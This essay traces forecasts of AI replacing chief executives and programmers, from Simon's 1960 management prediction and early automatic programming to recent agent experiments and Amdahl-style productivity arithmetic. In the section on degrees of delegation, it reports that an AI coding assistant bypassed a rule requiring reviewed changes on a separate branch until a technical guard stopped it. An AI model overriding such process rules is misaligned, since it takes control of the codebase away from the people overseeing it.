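# AI chief executives and AI programmers: what was forecast and what has happened

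## The two jobs and what it would mean to automate them

Since the 1950s, economists, computer scientists and businesspeople have forecast that machines would take over the jobs of running companies and writing software. A chief executive (CEO) is the top officer of a company, who sets its direction, allocates its money and people, and answers to the board. A programmer, or software developer, turns a description of what a computer should do into a program that does it. Herbert Simon, an American economist and one of the founders of AI research, published his forecast about company management in 1960. Work on having machines write programs from such descriptions, once called "automatic programming", goes back to the 1950s. By late 2026 AI systems were running small online businesses and writing whole applications, so there is now some evidence to test the forecasts against. Judging that evidence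 depends on what the two jobs involve and what would count as taking them over.

### What a chief executive does

The core of a chief executive's job is to set policy and overall direction "within guidelines set up by a board of directors", according to My Next Move's *Chief Executives*, a job description built on US Department of Labor data. Chief executives also prepare budgets and direct how the company uses its money. Indiana Career Explorer's *Salary Breakdown* adds appointing department heads. My Next Move doesn't mention negotiation, but it is hard to picture the job without it, since chief executives have to deal with groups that include shareholders, customers, employees, the board, the media and government (Porter and Nohria, *How CEOs Manage Time*).

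The board of directors appoints and supervises the chief executive, and its members owe legal duties to the company. The chief executive has wide powers, but the board can refuse a plan or dismiss the person who proposed it.

Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard also measured how chief executives spend their time. They asked the assistants of 27 chief executives to record their bosses' days in 15-minute blocks for three months. The companies had average revenue of $13.1 billion, and the executives worked 62.5 hours a week, according to Fortune's newsletter (2018). About 37 meetings a week filled about 72 percent of that time, according to a Fortune article (2018) published a day earlier, and the executives spent about 36 percent of their time reacting to issues as they came up. The sample is small and limited to very large firms, and the head of a ten-person company surely has a different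 week. Still, most of the job as measured is talking to people, and a system that writes good strategy papers would do only a small part of it.

### How software gets made

Building software starts with specifying what the program should do and designing its parts and how they fit together. A programmer then writes and tests the code. In code review, a colleague checks the proposed change before the team accepts it and "merges" it into the shared version of the program. The team then releases the result to the production system, the live version that customers use, and maintains it, often for years. *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (2026) points out that software engineers have long resisted reducing their discipline to writing code. In *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues used interviews at Microsoft to list sixteen activities in a developer's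 week, including security compliance, customer support tickets and mentoring.

One recent project illustrates what work remains when AI writes all the code. Barbara Weber of the University of St. Gallen built an exam-grading application this way, and the first version took three working days. Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti (2026), in *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce*, report problems at most other stages of development. A report for students met its specification exactly but was still wrong, because the specification called for checkboxes and the students needed readable feedback. Four features passed every automated test and then failed in use. A more serious fault made edits to one exam appear in another. Several hundred tests passed without catching it, and it was found by a person looking at the screen. The first release to a server ran into four further problems. This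 is only one project, and checking was unusually easy because Weber was developer, user and subject expert at once. Checking presumably takes more effort when it needs other people.

### Tasks and occupations

A task is a single piece of work, such as drafting a budget or writing a software test. An occupation is a set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do and answer for. When software automates one task, the person usually moves on to the others. To replace the occupation, software has to do all of the tasks, including those that nobody wrote down.

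Automation has rarely eliminated an entire occupation. James Bessen of Boston University examined the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census and found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 he could largely attribute to automation, according to Time. That record offers limited reassurance, because it predates language models and an occupation can stay on a census list while employing far fewer people. Estimates of AI's reach vary widely depending on what researchers count. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) cites a finding that 80 percent of US workers hold jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks are exposed to language models. It also cites research from before language models, which found that only 9 to 14 percent of jobs across OECD countries were at high risk of automation once researchers looked at the tasks within each occupation.

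Part of the reason is that tasks depend on each other. Imas observes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that code that only partly works does not count as part of a programmer's job done. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models this by multiplying the qualities of the tasks, so five tasks each done at 90 percent of full quality give a result worth 59 percent. The worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling. In the model, pay can rise under partial automation, and any index that simply averages the tasks exposed to AI overstates job losses. These results hold only while some task still needs a person, because once a machine does the last one well enough,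 the worker has no remaining task to spend the freed time on.

The order of the steps in a job also affects which ones are automated. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, model a firm that automates neighbouring steps as a chain. Whether a step is automated therefore depends on the steps next to it as well as on comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever is relatively better at it. The number of people an occupation employs depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent.

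### Language models and agents

A language model is an AI system that produces text or code in reply to instructions. It learns from large amounts of text rather than from rules written by its developers. The developers show it billions or trillions of examples and adjust the strength of its internal connections when it makes mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. They then refine it, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer and partly, in mathematics and code, by rewarding correct answers, which a program can check.

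Programming is easier to automate than management because its results can be checked automatically. A test can show in seconds whether a function returns the right number, but no such test exists for a merger. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) puts product strategy in the category of work that is hardest to hand over to a machine, because much of it is new each time and the machine cannot verify its own answer.

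A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. An agent with an email account and a means of payment can place an order with a supplier, whereas a chatbot can only draft one. For programming, the tools are typically a file editor and a way to run programs and tests.

An agent also needs memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes how agents keep longer-term information outside it, in databases or files. A business runs for months and work on a large program spans many sessions, so an agent without notes loses track of a supplier's terms or the reason for a design choice. Weber's assistant did not retain the state of the work between sessions, so written hand-off notes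 had to carry it over.

The length of the task also matters. Liang calculates that if an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes a 100-step task without error only 36.6 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, the figure is 0.6 percent. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch above 80 percent, a person would have to check the 99-percent agent about every 22 steps. Assuming independence is pessimistic, since an agent can notice a failed step and try again. But the calculation explains how a system can do ten-minute jobs well and still fail at running a shop for a year.

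Definitions of an agent differ on supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents as working with little to no human oversight, while the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* requires only "a degree of autonomy". The same agent can work under close supervision in one company and almost none in another, so it seems better to treat supervision separately from the definition.

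### Four degrees of delegation

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes five levels, named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Those levels describe how a person and an agent share day-to-day work. A coarser scale based on who decides is enough to compare companies with software projects.

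| Degree | Executive example | Programming example |
|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | A language model drafts three budgets and the chief executive picks one | An assistant suggests the next lines of code and the programmer accepts or ignores them |
| It acts after human approval | An agent prepares an offer to a supplier and sends it once the chief executive agrees | An agent writes a change and merges it once a programmer approves |
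| It acts alone within limits | An agent orders stock and sets prices under a monthly spending cap | An agent writes and tests code on a separate copy, with no access to the production system |
| It holds the final authority | Software sets the company's budget, and neither an officer nor the board can overturn it | An agent merges and releases its own changes, and nobody can block or reverse them |

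A system's announced authority may differ from what it can do. On the fifth day of Weber's project, a new rule required every change to be made on a separate branch and checked before merging, but the assistant bypassed the rule the same day. The limit held only after a technical guard on day six stopped the assistant from writing to the main version. Approval can also fail as a check when users stop paying attention and give what *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* calls "meaningless approvals".

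A human chief executive does not hold final authority in this sense, because the board can overrule any decision. A machine could therefore do the whole job without final authority, provided it could act alone within limits as wide as the human's. The distinction between acting alone within limits and holding final authority also resolves an apparent disagreement between two papers. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, whereas *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* puts two research systems, Voyager and The AI Scientist, at its highest level. That level still includes an emergency off switch, so whoever holds the switch keeps final authority.

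### The bottleneck formula

Automating one stage completely may still change the whole job rather little. The bottleneck is the part of a job that nobody has sped up, and it limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the argument about computer hardware in 1967, and it carries over to people's work:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of working time spent on tasks that get faster, and s is how many times faster those tasks get. The other tasks still take 1 − p of the old working time, and the faster ones now take p/s. The sum is the new working time as a fraction of the old.

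Suppose a project takes 100 hours and writing code takes 30 of them. If writing code becomes ten times faster, it takes 3 hours and the project takes 73, which makes the whole project 1.37 times faster. Even if writing code took no time, the other 70 hours would remain, so faster code writing alone can't make the project more than 1.43 times faster.

The 30 percent figure for time spent writing code falls within a wide range of survey estimates. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026), 21 developers at the software company SAP put writing code at 29 percent of their week. Kumar and colleagues surveyed 484 developers at Microsoft and got about 11 percent. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites two industry surveys that found 16 percent, and a third that found more than 60 percent by counting debugging and refactoring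 (tidying up existing code) as coding.

| Share of time on writing code | Source | Speed-up if writing is ten times faster | Speed-up if writing takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | Kumar and colleagues | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 16% | *Knowledge Activation*, two surveys | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| 29% | Brandebusemeyer and colleagues | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| 60% | *Knowledge Activation*, broad definition | 2.17 | 2.50 |

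These shares are developers' own estimates, and only 8 percent of the developers Kumar and colleagues invited completed the survey. Even so, the result depends far more on what counts as writing code than on whether the machine is ten times faster or infinitely fast.

The formula assumes that the other stages take as long as before, but they may take more or less time. Checking may take longer. In interviews for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), one participant said that reviewing AI-written code by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. That compares two stages of working with AI, so it does not show that review takes longer than it did before. But Weber and colleagues cite a company where output doubled and so did the load on reviewers. In the 100-hour project, 27 extra hours of checking would cancel the gain. AI may also speed up stages other than writing code.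 Writing, debugging and running tests made up 53 percent of the week at SAP, and if all three became ten times faster, the whole job would become 1.92 times faster.

The same calculation applies to chief executives. They spend 72 percent of their time in meetings, so software that did all their other work instantly would make them only 1.39 times faster. For a larger gain, the software would have to shorten meetings or attend them in the executive's place.

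### Questions for every case

Four questions apply to each forecast and experiment from Simon's essay onwards: what the forecaster expected, by when, what authority the system held (from giving advice to having the final say), and how people measured success. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of the time it saves, because a machine could write every line of a program and make the whole project only 1.43 times faster.

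In Weber's application, the teacher answers for grading mistakes. The software proposes a score for each exam answer but doesn't record one until the teacher accepts or changes the proposal, and a log keeps both the proposal and the teacher's decision. A student who disputes a grade can take it up with the teacher.

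## Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast for company management

### Forecasts of the 1950s

In 1955, five years before Simon's forecast, Russell Ackoff predicted "automatic management", in which computers would manage companies. Ackoff was an American specialist in operations research, the use of mathematics to improve an organisation's decisions. Companies had hardly started using computers. *Computers as Tools for Management*, an article from the same period, describes American industry as only then ready to move from speculation to trials. Most of the business uses planned by then were ways to process data faster.

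Simon was already making larger claims in a 1957 lecture written with his colleague Allen Newell. He said there were now machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and he expected them to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", according to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020).

In "Management in the 1980s", a 1958 Harvard Business Review article, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler considered how computers might affect managers, mainly middle managers, who rank between first-line supervisors and top executives. They expected computers to take over much of these managers' planning. They also expected many middle-management jobs to become more routine and lose status and pay, while top executives took back decisions they had delegated. A footnote in Myers's *The Impact of Computers on Management* later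 listed the article among predictions that extrapolated the rapid development of the 1950s into the 1980s.

Other experts went further and predicted that middle management would disappear by 1980, as Drucker recalls in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*. They expected that the computer would make all the decisions, or that top management would make them using a "total information system".

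### The argument of Simon's essay

In 1960 the business school at the Carnegie Institute of Technology marked its tenth anniversary with a book, and the book's editors asked Simon to answer the question "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" His answer looked ahead to 1985. He reprinted the essay in *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965). The economist Richard Langlois quotes the essay's main passages and defends most of them in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002).

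Simon observed that programmers were learning to write programs for complex "thinking" and "deciding" tasks, and that companies were quickly automating production and clerical work. He concluded that in "much less than twenty-five years" people would have "the technical capability of substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations", from the payroll clerk's to the chief executive's. Over the same period, he expected scientists to develop a well-tested theory of human thought and how it interacts with emotions, attitudes and values.

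Simon wrote that a forecast that people will be able to build thinking machines "says nothing of how we shall use them". He expected companies to divide work by comparative advantage, so a person could keep a task that a machine did better if the machine's advantage was greater in other work. *What have computers to do with management?*, a 1959 RAND Corporation paper, similarly argued that once programmers solve the technical problems, the choice between person and computer depends less on feasibility and more on the economic and other consequences.

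Simon then asked where people's comparative advantage lay. Engines had replaced human muscle almost everywhere, and machines had taken over many simple, repetitive sequences of looking, thinking and handling. People still had the advantage of a brain that can work on any kind of problem, flexible senses and hands, and legs that can carry them over rough ground. Simon said it would be surprising if machines did not match the brain's problem-solving "within the next decade". He thought replacing eyes, hands and legs was much further off, which implied that an executive at a desk would be easier to replace than a mechanic.

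Simon also pointed out that a machine need not be flexible if its surroundings are simple. A company can build a machine that adapts to a changing environment, or it can simplify and stabilise the environment to suit the machine.

Simon concluded that some people would do small tasks that were not worth automating, and others would maintain the machines. Bosses would deal with whatever was not routine, but companies would need less supervision. Designers would create products and processes, and Simon counted top managers among them because they design organisations. Many people would work in personal services, and "perhaps more of us will be salesmen".

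Simon told the editors that machines would be able to manage the corporation, but that people would still do a good part of the managing.

### Investment decisions and employee grievances

Simon illustrated the argument by supposing that computers are 100 times faster than executives at making investment decisions but only 10 times faster at handling employee grievances, with no difference in quality. He expected companies to use computers for the investments and executives for the grievances, even though computers would be faster at both.

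Some invented numbers show why. Say an executive can make one investment decision or settle one grievance in a day. A computer can then make 100 investment decisions or settle 10 grievances. A company with one computer and ten executives could divide the work in either of these ways:

| Who does what | Investment decisions per day | Grievances settled per day |
|---|---|---|
| Executives invest, the computer settles grievances | 10 | 10 |
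| The computer invests, executives settle grievances | 100 | 10 |

The second arrangement settles as many grievances as the first and makes ten times as many investment decisions. This is because a computer can make ten investment decisions in the time it takes to settle one grievance, while an executive can make only one.

Simon applied the same reasoning to office staff. If computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, he expected there to be fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers per thousand employees.

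The computer in the example has more authority than a machine that only advises, because it makes the investment decisions. But the comparison of speeds doesn't show who answers to the board when an investment fails. It also leaves the executive with a job that is mostly dealing with people. That resembles the meeting-filled week that Porter and Nohria recorded, although chief executives may well have spent their days that way before computers too.

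### Computers in management up to 1985

Companies adopted computers quickly for routine work. Myers (1965), in *The Impact of EDP on Management Organization and Managerial Work*, judged that electronic data processing had already substantially affected how companies organised management, and that the major effects were probably still to come. *Information Systems in Management Science*, published a few years later, reported that companies used computers widely for payroll, billing and sales statistics, and even for blending gasoline and sausages. But it found "tremendous resistance to the encroachment of the computer into management domains" beyond such operations.

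Many companies tried to bring computers into management. The historian Haigh describes how the idea of a "management information system" spread through American business from 1959 to the end of the 1960s. The staff who promoted it had previously managed forms, office machines and clerical procedures. They hoped the new label would extend their control to management reports, the restructuring of organisations and strategic planning. By the late 1970s most large organisations had computerised their billing and payroll, and inventory control systems were common, but senior managers were in no immediate danger of being replaced.

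*Will Management Be Automated By 1975*, a short note from 1968, answered yes if automation meant systems planning, investment in the latest machines, fast reaction to customers, or mathematics beyond simple arithmetic. All four would give managers better tools, but a person could still make every decision. The note treated separately the idea that a company could make all its decisions in advance and that people were not the most important ingredient in a business. Only this last sense of automation comes close to what Simon said machines would be capable of.

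Simon's technical forecast failed by his own dates. He had expected machines to match human problem-solving within about a decade, and Langlois concedes that nobody remembers the 1970s for that. By 1985 computers calculated wages and tracked stock, but no machine could negotiate with a union, choose a department head or defend a plan to a board. In a 1994 interview that Langlois cites, Simon nevertheless said that all his predictions had come true except the one that a computer would beat the world chess champion. That claim is hard to reconcile with "any and all human functions". The forecast is difficult to judge partly because Simon attached no test to it. As Langlois says of the decade-long deadline, the verdict depends on what one counts as duplicating human abilities.

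### The number of managers

The forecasts about middle managers are easier to check, since companies can count their managers. Drucker wrote that "very few predictions have been disproven so fast and so completely". Middle management began a twenty-year boom just as the experts announced its end. In many companies, the layer between the first-line supervisor and the top grew three or four times faster than sales, even before adjusting for inflation, according to *Slimming Management's Midriff*, a chapter from another of Drucker's books. He suspected that it had grown even faster in small and medium-sized companies.

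The growth seems to have continued. *What's the Future of Middle Management?* (Gavett and Sawhney, 2025) reports that middle managers now make up a larger proportion of the US labour force, despite predictions that they would disappear. Drucker compares managers with sales, while Gavett and Sawhney compare them with all workers, so the two comparisons do not form a continuous series. "Middle manager" is also a loose category, and some of the rise may come from companies giving the title to people who manage nobody. Still, both comparisons show growth rather than disappearance.

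One explanation is that systematising work creates managers as well as replacing them. Langlois quotes Shoshana Zuboff, who studied how information technology changes work. In her account, companies took the parts of the executive's job that they could write down as procedures and moved them to a lower level, where they became the work of middle managers. A similar process produced clerical jobs. Executives kept their jobs, and companies came to value them more highly as the holders of the organisation's skill.

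The growth in the number of managers is stronger evidence against Leavitt and Whisler's forecast than against Simon's, because Simon expected managers to keep handling exceptions. It also counts against Simon, who thought companies would need less supervision. But the number of managers is poor evidence about the effect of computers either way, because it also depends on how large companies become, how many products they sell and how much regulation they face.

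### Langlois's defence of the forecast

Langlois argues that the predictions of the 1960 essay "hold up remarkably well", and he adds an economic reason why machines would stay narrow. Early explorers crossed the American West on foot because people can walk over almost any ground. Once enough people wanted to travel, railway companies laid track so that trains, which are fast but inflexible, could make the journey. At high volume, it is almost always cheaper to simplify the surroundings than to build a machine flexible enough to handle them as they are. Langlois therefore expected companies to keep building what he calls "idiots-savants", machines that do a few things extremely well.

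Such machines can deal with variety as long as somebody has listed the possibilities beforehand. Dell's automated system could easily handle a customer's choice among many processors and disk drives for a personal computer, but it could not handle a request for something unlisted. Langlois assigns the unlisted cases to people, whom he calls "buffers" because they stand between an unpredictable world and a process that needs uniform inputs. A physician does this when she turns a patient's symptoms into a diagnosis that nurses and pharmacists can act on. Top managers are also buffers, and the more a company standardises its routine work, the more the remaining surprises move up to them.

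Langlois finds support in how jobs have shifted. Automatic telephone switches replaced switchboard operators, and highly trained technicians and later programmers looked after the switches. Employment as a whole moved towards services, as Simon had expected, but machines could still take over some personal services. Cash machines replaced bank tellers for routine withdrawals, whereas the automats of the 1950s, restaurants that sold food through machines, failed to displace waiters. Langlois thinks the outcomes differed because a bank could simplify its transactions more cheaply than a restaurant could simplify a meal.

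Simon named a capability and a deadline, and the deadline passed. Langlois replies that talk of "prediction" and "duplication" obscures the real issue, which is that brains and computers are different machines and economics determines which machines people build. He adds that the computer's trouble with open-ended problems reflects the success of the human brain more than the failure of computers. He may be right, but he is defending a different claim from Simon's, which was that the capability would exist whether or not companies chose to use it.

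The missed deadline also makes the second half of the essay harder to confirm. Comparative advantage explains who does the work when machines could do all of it. In 1985 computers could not settle grievances at all, so executives would have kept that work whether or not Simon's economics was right. The division of labour that Langlois observes therefore fits Simon's theory, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the machines weren't good enough.

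Since 2002, the case for building a separate machine for each task has also weakened. A single language model can draft a contract, answer a complaint and write a program, and its developer can spread the cost of training over all of those uses. Companies still simplify work to suit machines, but specialized machines are no longer clearly cheaper than general ones.

### When comparative advantage protects a job

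Once machines can do every task, Simon's argument holds only if computing capacity is scarce. In the worked example, the computer spends all day on investments because the company has a use for 100 investment decisions. If the company needed only ten, along with the same ten settled grievances, the computer would finish the investment decisions in a tenth of the day and settle nine grievances in the rest. The remaining grievance would give one executive a day's work, and the other nine would have none.

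Buying more computers has the same effect, because a company that can cheaply add a second machine no longer has to give up investment decisions to have a computer settle grievances. Executives keep the work only if computers have too much higher-value work to finish, either in the same company or for someone else who will pay to use them.

Simon told Creative Computing (1983) that only "within the last five or ten years" had computers become cheap and powerful enough to make many AI techniques cost-effective. For most of the quarter-century his 1960 forecast covered, then, a machine to do an executive's thinking would have been expensive even if the program had existed.

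Scarcity may keep an executive in work without keeping the pay at its old level. Suppose a day of computing costs r dollars, and the computer is k times faster than a person at some task. A company can then buy one person-day of that task from a computer for r/k, so it has no reason to pay a person more:

highest daily wage = r / k

With Simon's ratios and some invented prices for computing, the limits are these:

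| Cost of a day of computing | Highest wage for settling grievances (k = 10) | Highest wage for investment decisions (k = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
| $1,000 | $100 | $10 |
| $100 | $10 | $1 |

In every row, the executive earns ten times as much from handling grievances as from making investment decisions, so grievances remain the executive's comparative advantage. But each time the price of computing falls by a factor of ten, so does the limit on the executive's wage. An executive who won't work for less than $200 a day leaves once a day of computing costs less than $2,000. Cheaper computing should also lower the prices of whatever computers help to produce, which would offset some of the loss, though much less of it for someone who spends most of their income on housing.

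Simon did not expect people to run out of valuable work. In a letter to the New York Review of Books, Simon (1966) wrote that the world's economic problems "in this generation and the next" would be "problems of scarcity, not of intolerable abundance". He projected an average income of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, and doubted that anyone would have trouble spending it. He thought people should worry about poverty, population growth and nuclear weapons instead of automation.

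Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, apply his phrase to a less comfortable possibility. They describe two futures. In one, new kinds of expertise replace the old, and the main difficulty is getting workers through the change. In the other, cheaper and more capable machines make human expertise economically worthless, and democracies have to stay stable without a labour market that spreads income widely. Some things remain scarce in both futures, but labour may not be one of them. Each person would still have a comparative advantage in some task, but the wage for it could be too low to live on.

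The tasks left to people could also change. Simon's example relies on people being relatively good at dealing with other people. *Purpose, Not Prediction*, an analysis published by Stanford's business school, accepts that social skills are not a strength of AI for now but argues that this could change. It suggests that managers could still be needed if they stay better than AI at choosing an organisation's larger aims and keep the right to choose them. AI might catch up in that ability, as with investment decisions and grievances. But the right to set a company's goals comes from its owners and board, who could withhold it from a machine however fast or cheap it became.

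## Automatic programming from the 1950s to the 1980s

By the time Simon published his essay in 1960, IBM's customers already had software that did part of a programmer's job. A computer can carry out only the simple instructions that its makers built into it. A compiler is a program that translates text in a more readable language into those instructions. A programmer using FORTRAN, the language IBM released in 1957, could write a line like this one, in which the asterisk means multiplication:

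`PAY = HOURS * RATE - TAX`

Without a compiler, the programmer had to write a separate instruction for each step:

1. Copy the number stored at HOURS into the arithmetic unit.
2. Multiply it by the number stored at RATE.
3. Subtract the number stored at TAX.
4. Store the result at PAY.

For a longer formula, the compiler also has to work out the order of the steps. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes how the FORTRAN compiler gave each operation a level number and produced the instructions in that order. The compiler also avoided repeating calculations, so if a formula used B/2 twice, the finished program calculated it once. But if the programmer subtracted the tax instead of adding it, the compiler translated the formula as written.

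### What IBM promised for FORTRAN

John Backus, who led the FORTRAN project, recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that before 1954 almost all programmers wrote machine instructions or short codes that stood for them. "Automatic programming" could then mean as little as writing an abbreviation in place of a number. The more ambitious systems made the computer five or ten times slower. Promoters claimed these systems had an almost human ability to understand what a user wanted, but programmers who looked closely found clumsy clerical aids. Most programmers concluded that nobody could automate the writing of efficient programs.

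In its preliminary report on FORTRAN, IBM (1954) broke down each dollar that a customer spent on solving an average problem by computer. Less than 25 cents went on analysing the problem and planning the program. More than 25 cents paid people to write the instructions (coding) and to find and fix the errors (debugging). Computer time for debugging took about another 25 cents, and running the finished program took the rest. IBM wrote that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging", so a problem should cost less than half as much to solve. It expected the total time to fall by an even larger proportion, because coding and debugging usually took more than three-quarters of it.

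Even on IBM's own figures, then, getting rid of coding and debugging altogether would only have roughly halved the bill.

In late 1954 and early 1955 the team told customers that the compiler would be ready in about six months, and it kept giving that estimate until it finished in April 1957. Backus later called the 1954 report "hopelessly optimistic" about debugging. The team had expected so few errors that the first version did little to help programmers find them.

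FORTRAN did make coding much faster. Backus and colleagues describe a programmer who took a one-day course and wrote a program of 47 statements in four hours. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The first results were wrong, so he found the faulty statement, rewrote it and ran the program again. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. The team chose this example itself and admitted that one case is a poor measure. The team aimed to cut coding and debugging to less than a fifth of the previous work. By IBM's 1954 figures, a cut to exactly a fifth would have reduced the cost of a dollar's work to about 60 cents.

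Customers adopted FORTRAN quickly. In April 1958, more than half of 26 surveyed sites with an IBM 704, the computer the team wrote FORTRAN for, used the language for most of their problems. By that autumn, the compiler was producing more than half of the instructions that ran on 704s. Programmers still had to decide what to calculate and notice when the answer was wrong.

### COBOL and managers who read programs

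FORTRAN looked like algebra, which suited engineers. In 1959 a committee of computer manufacturers and government users began designing COBOL, a business language that used English words. A COBOL program could contain the sentence "SUBTRACT TAX FROM GROSS-PAY GIVING NET-PAY". Supporters hoped managers could read such programs and check that they followed company policy, and some hoped managers would write them.

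A manager can read that sentence, but to know whether the payroll is right, the manager also has to know what GROSS-PAY contains at that moment, which depends on many other sentences and the order in which the computer carries them out. The English words made the notation less intimidating but did not simplify the logic. COBOL became one of the most widely used languages in business, and the people who wrote it were mostly professional programmers.

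### Programs from formal specifications

A more radical idea was to let the user state what a program should achieve and have the computer work out how. *Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1979) describes a system called DEDALUS that did this. The user supplied a formal specification, which stated the program's purpose in mathematical language without giving a method. DEDALUS then repeatedly transformed the specification according to fixed rules until it became a program. Many of the rules expressed facts about the program's subject matter, such as numbers or lists.

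The greatest common divisor illustrates how such a derivation works. The specification defines it as the largest whole number that divides both x and y, with no mention of remainders or repetition. Every whole number divides zero, so if x is zero the answer is y. Otherwise, any number that divides both x and y also divides the remainder when y is divided by x, so the remainder can replace y. Repeating this step gives a complete method. For 12 and 18, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves zero, so the answer is 6.

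Generating a program from a formal specification worked when somebody could state the program's purpose exactly in a line or two, as with finding a common divisor. Nobody has an equally short and exact definition of a good airline booking system. Writing a long formal specification without mistakes took skills at least as rare as a programmer's.

### The Programmer's Apprentice

Researchers at MIT assumed instead that a person would stay in charge. From the 1970s, Charles Rich, Howard Shrobe, Richard Waters and others worked on the Programmer's Apprentice, an assistant meant to help a programmer write, debug and change software. The programmer would supply the design, and the assistant would provide standard pieces of program, which the researchers called clichés, and keep track of how they fitted together.

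The researchers had to describe each cliché by hand before the assistant could use it. They also wanted the assistant to store the reasons for each design choice, so that a later programmer would not accidentally undo something important. *Towards a Programmer's Apprentice Again* (2015) identifies recording these reasons as the troublesome part. It was "often a burdensome and thankless task" because the programmer had to stop programming to explain.

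### Selling programming to non-programmers

James Martin, a British consultant who had worked for IBM, brought the idea to business readers in 1981 with his book *Application Development Without Programmers*. Martin argued that the number of computers was growing much faster than the number of programmers, so people would have to put most computers to work at least partly without programmers. Large companies already had years-long backlogs of requested programs. He proposed giving office staff tools that produced reports and simple applications from a description. A sales manager would name the records to search and the columns to print, and the tool would produce the report.

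Such tools worked well for storing, finding and listing records, but somebody had to write ordinary code when a company needed something the tools did not provide, such as an unusual pricing rule or a link to another system. Martin's argument was also about a shortage of programmers, and it did not depend on programmers disappearing, because the backlog would have kept them busy.

The same year, a small British company called D.J. "AI" Systems began selling The Last One, a program generator for personal computers. The name suggested that no one would need to write another program. The user built a flowchart by choosing steps from menus and answered questions about the files involved. The software then produced a program in BASIC, a simple language that most small computers could run. It suited small record-keeping jobs, but the user still had to work out the steps and put them in the right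 order, which is a large part of programming. To add a step that was missing from the menus, the user had to edit the BASIC.

### The number of programmers

The 1950 US census had no category for programmers. The 1970 census counted roughly 160,000, and the government's household survey counted about 440,000 in 1983, plus more than 250,000 systems analysts, who work out what a program should do. The two counts used different definitions of the occupation, so the exact growth rate is uncertain, but the number of people paid to program rose rapidly over three decades in which tools were automating parts of the work. Cheaper programming can raise employment if customers respond by ordering much more software. Falling computer prices probably mattered more, since every new machine needed programs.

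Many people did come to use computers without their own programmers, though mostly through software already written elsewhere rather than automatic programming. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, explains this in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) by comparing the prices of hardware and software. In 1960 the buyer of a $2 million computer could afford another $250,000 for a custom payroll program. In the 1980s the same program would have cost five times as much as a $50,000 office machine, so buyers of such machines bought a standard package and changed their payroll procedures to suit it. Spreadsheets took over many jobs that companies would once have given to a COBOL programmer. Brooks reckoned that selling n copies of a program multiplies its developers' productivity by n.

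### Parnas on the meaning of the term

In June 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist with long experience of military software, resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for a planned missile defence system. The eight short essays he submitted with his resignation were published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). In one of them he considered whether automatic programming could produce the system's software.

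The oldest paper on automatic programming that Parnas knew of dated from the 1940s, when programmers punched holes in paper tape. In it, Saul Gorn concluded that automatic programming was feasible, by which he meant a system in which the programmer would write a short code and the computer would punch the right holes. Later, people used the same phrase for FORTRAN. Parnas concluded that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time.

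Parnas then argued that if the specification describes a method for solving the problem, writing it is programming, and little has changed. If it describes only the result, the computer has to find a method, and the program it produces is usually "woefully inefficient". He did not think the second approach would become practical for systems with limited computing power and strict deadlines. He also pointed out that people make mistakes in specifications of this kind, as they do in programs.

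Parnas's last objection was that nobody knew enough about a future missile attack to write a specification that anyone could trust, so even a perfect translator of specifications would not help. Elsewhere in the essays he wrote that engineers working on ordinary software also often can't decide what a system should do until they have a version to try, unless they have built a similar one before.

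The argument about the word is historically sound, but it is weak evidence of how much automation can achieve. Moving from machine instructions to FORTRAN was only a change of language, yet it probably gave programmers their largest productivity gain up to then.

### Brooks's arithmetic

More broadly, Brooks predicted that no single development in technology or management would improve productivity, reliability or simplicity tenfold within a decade. He expected steady work on many smaller improvements to add up to a tenfold gain.

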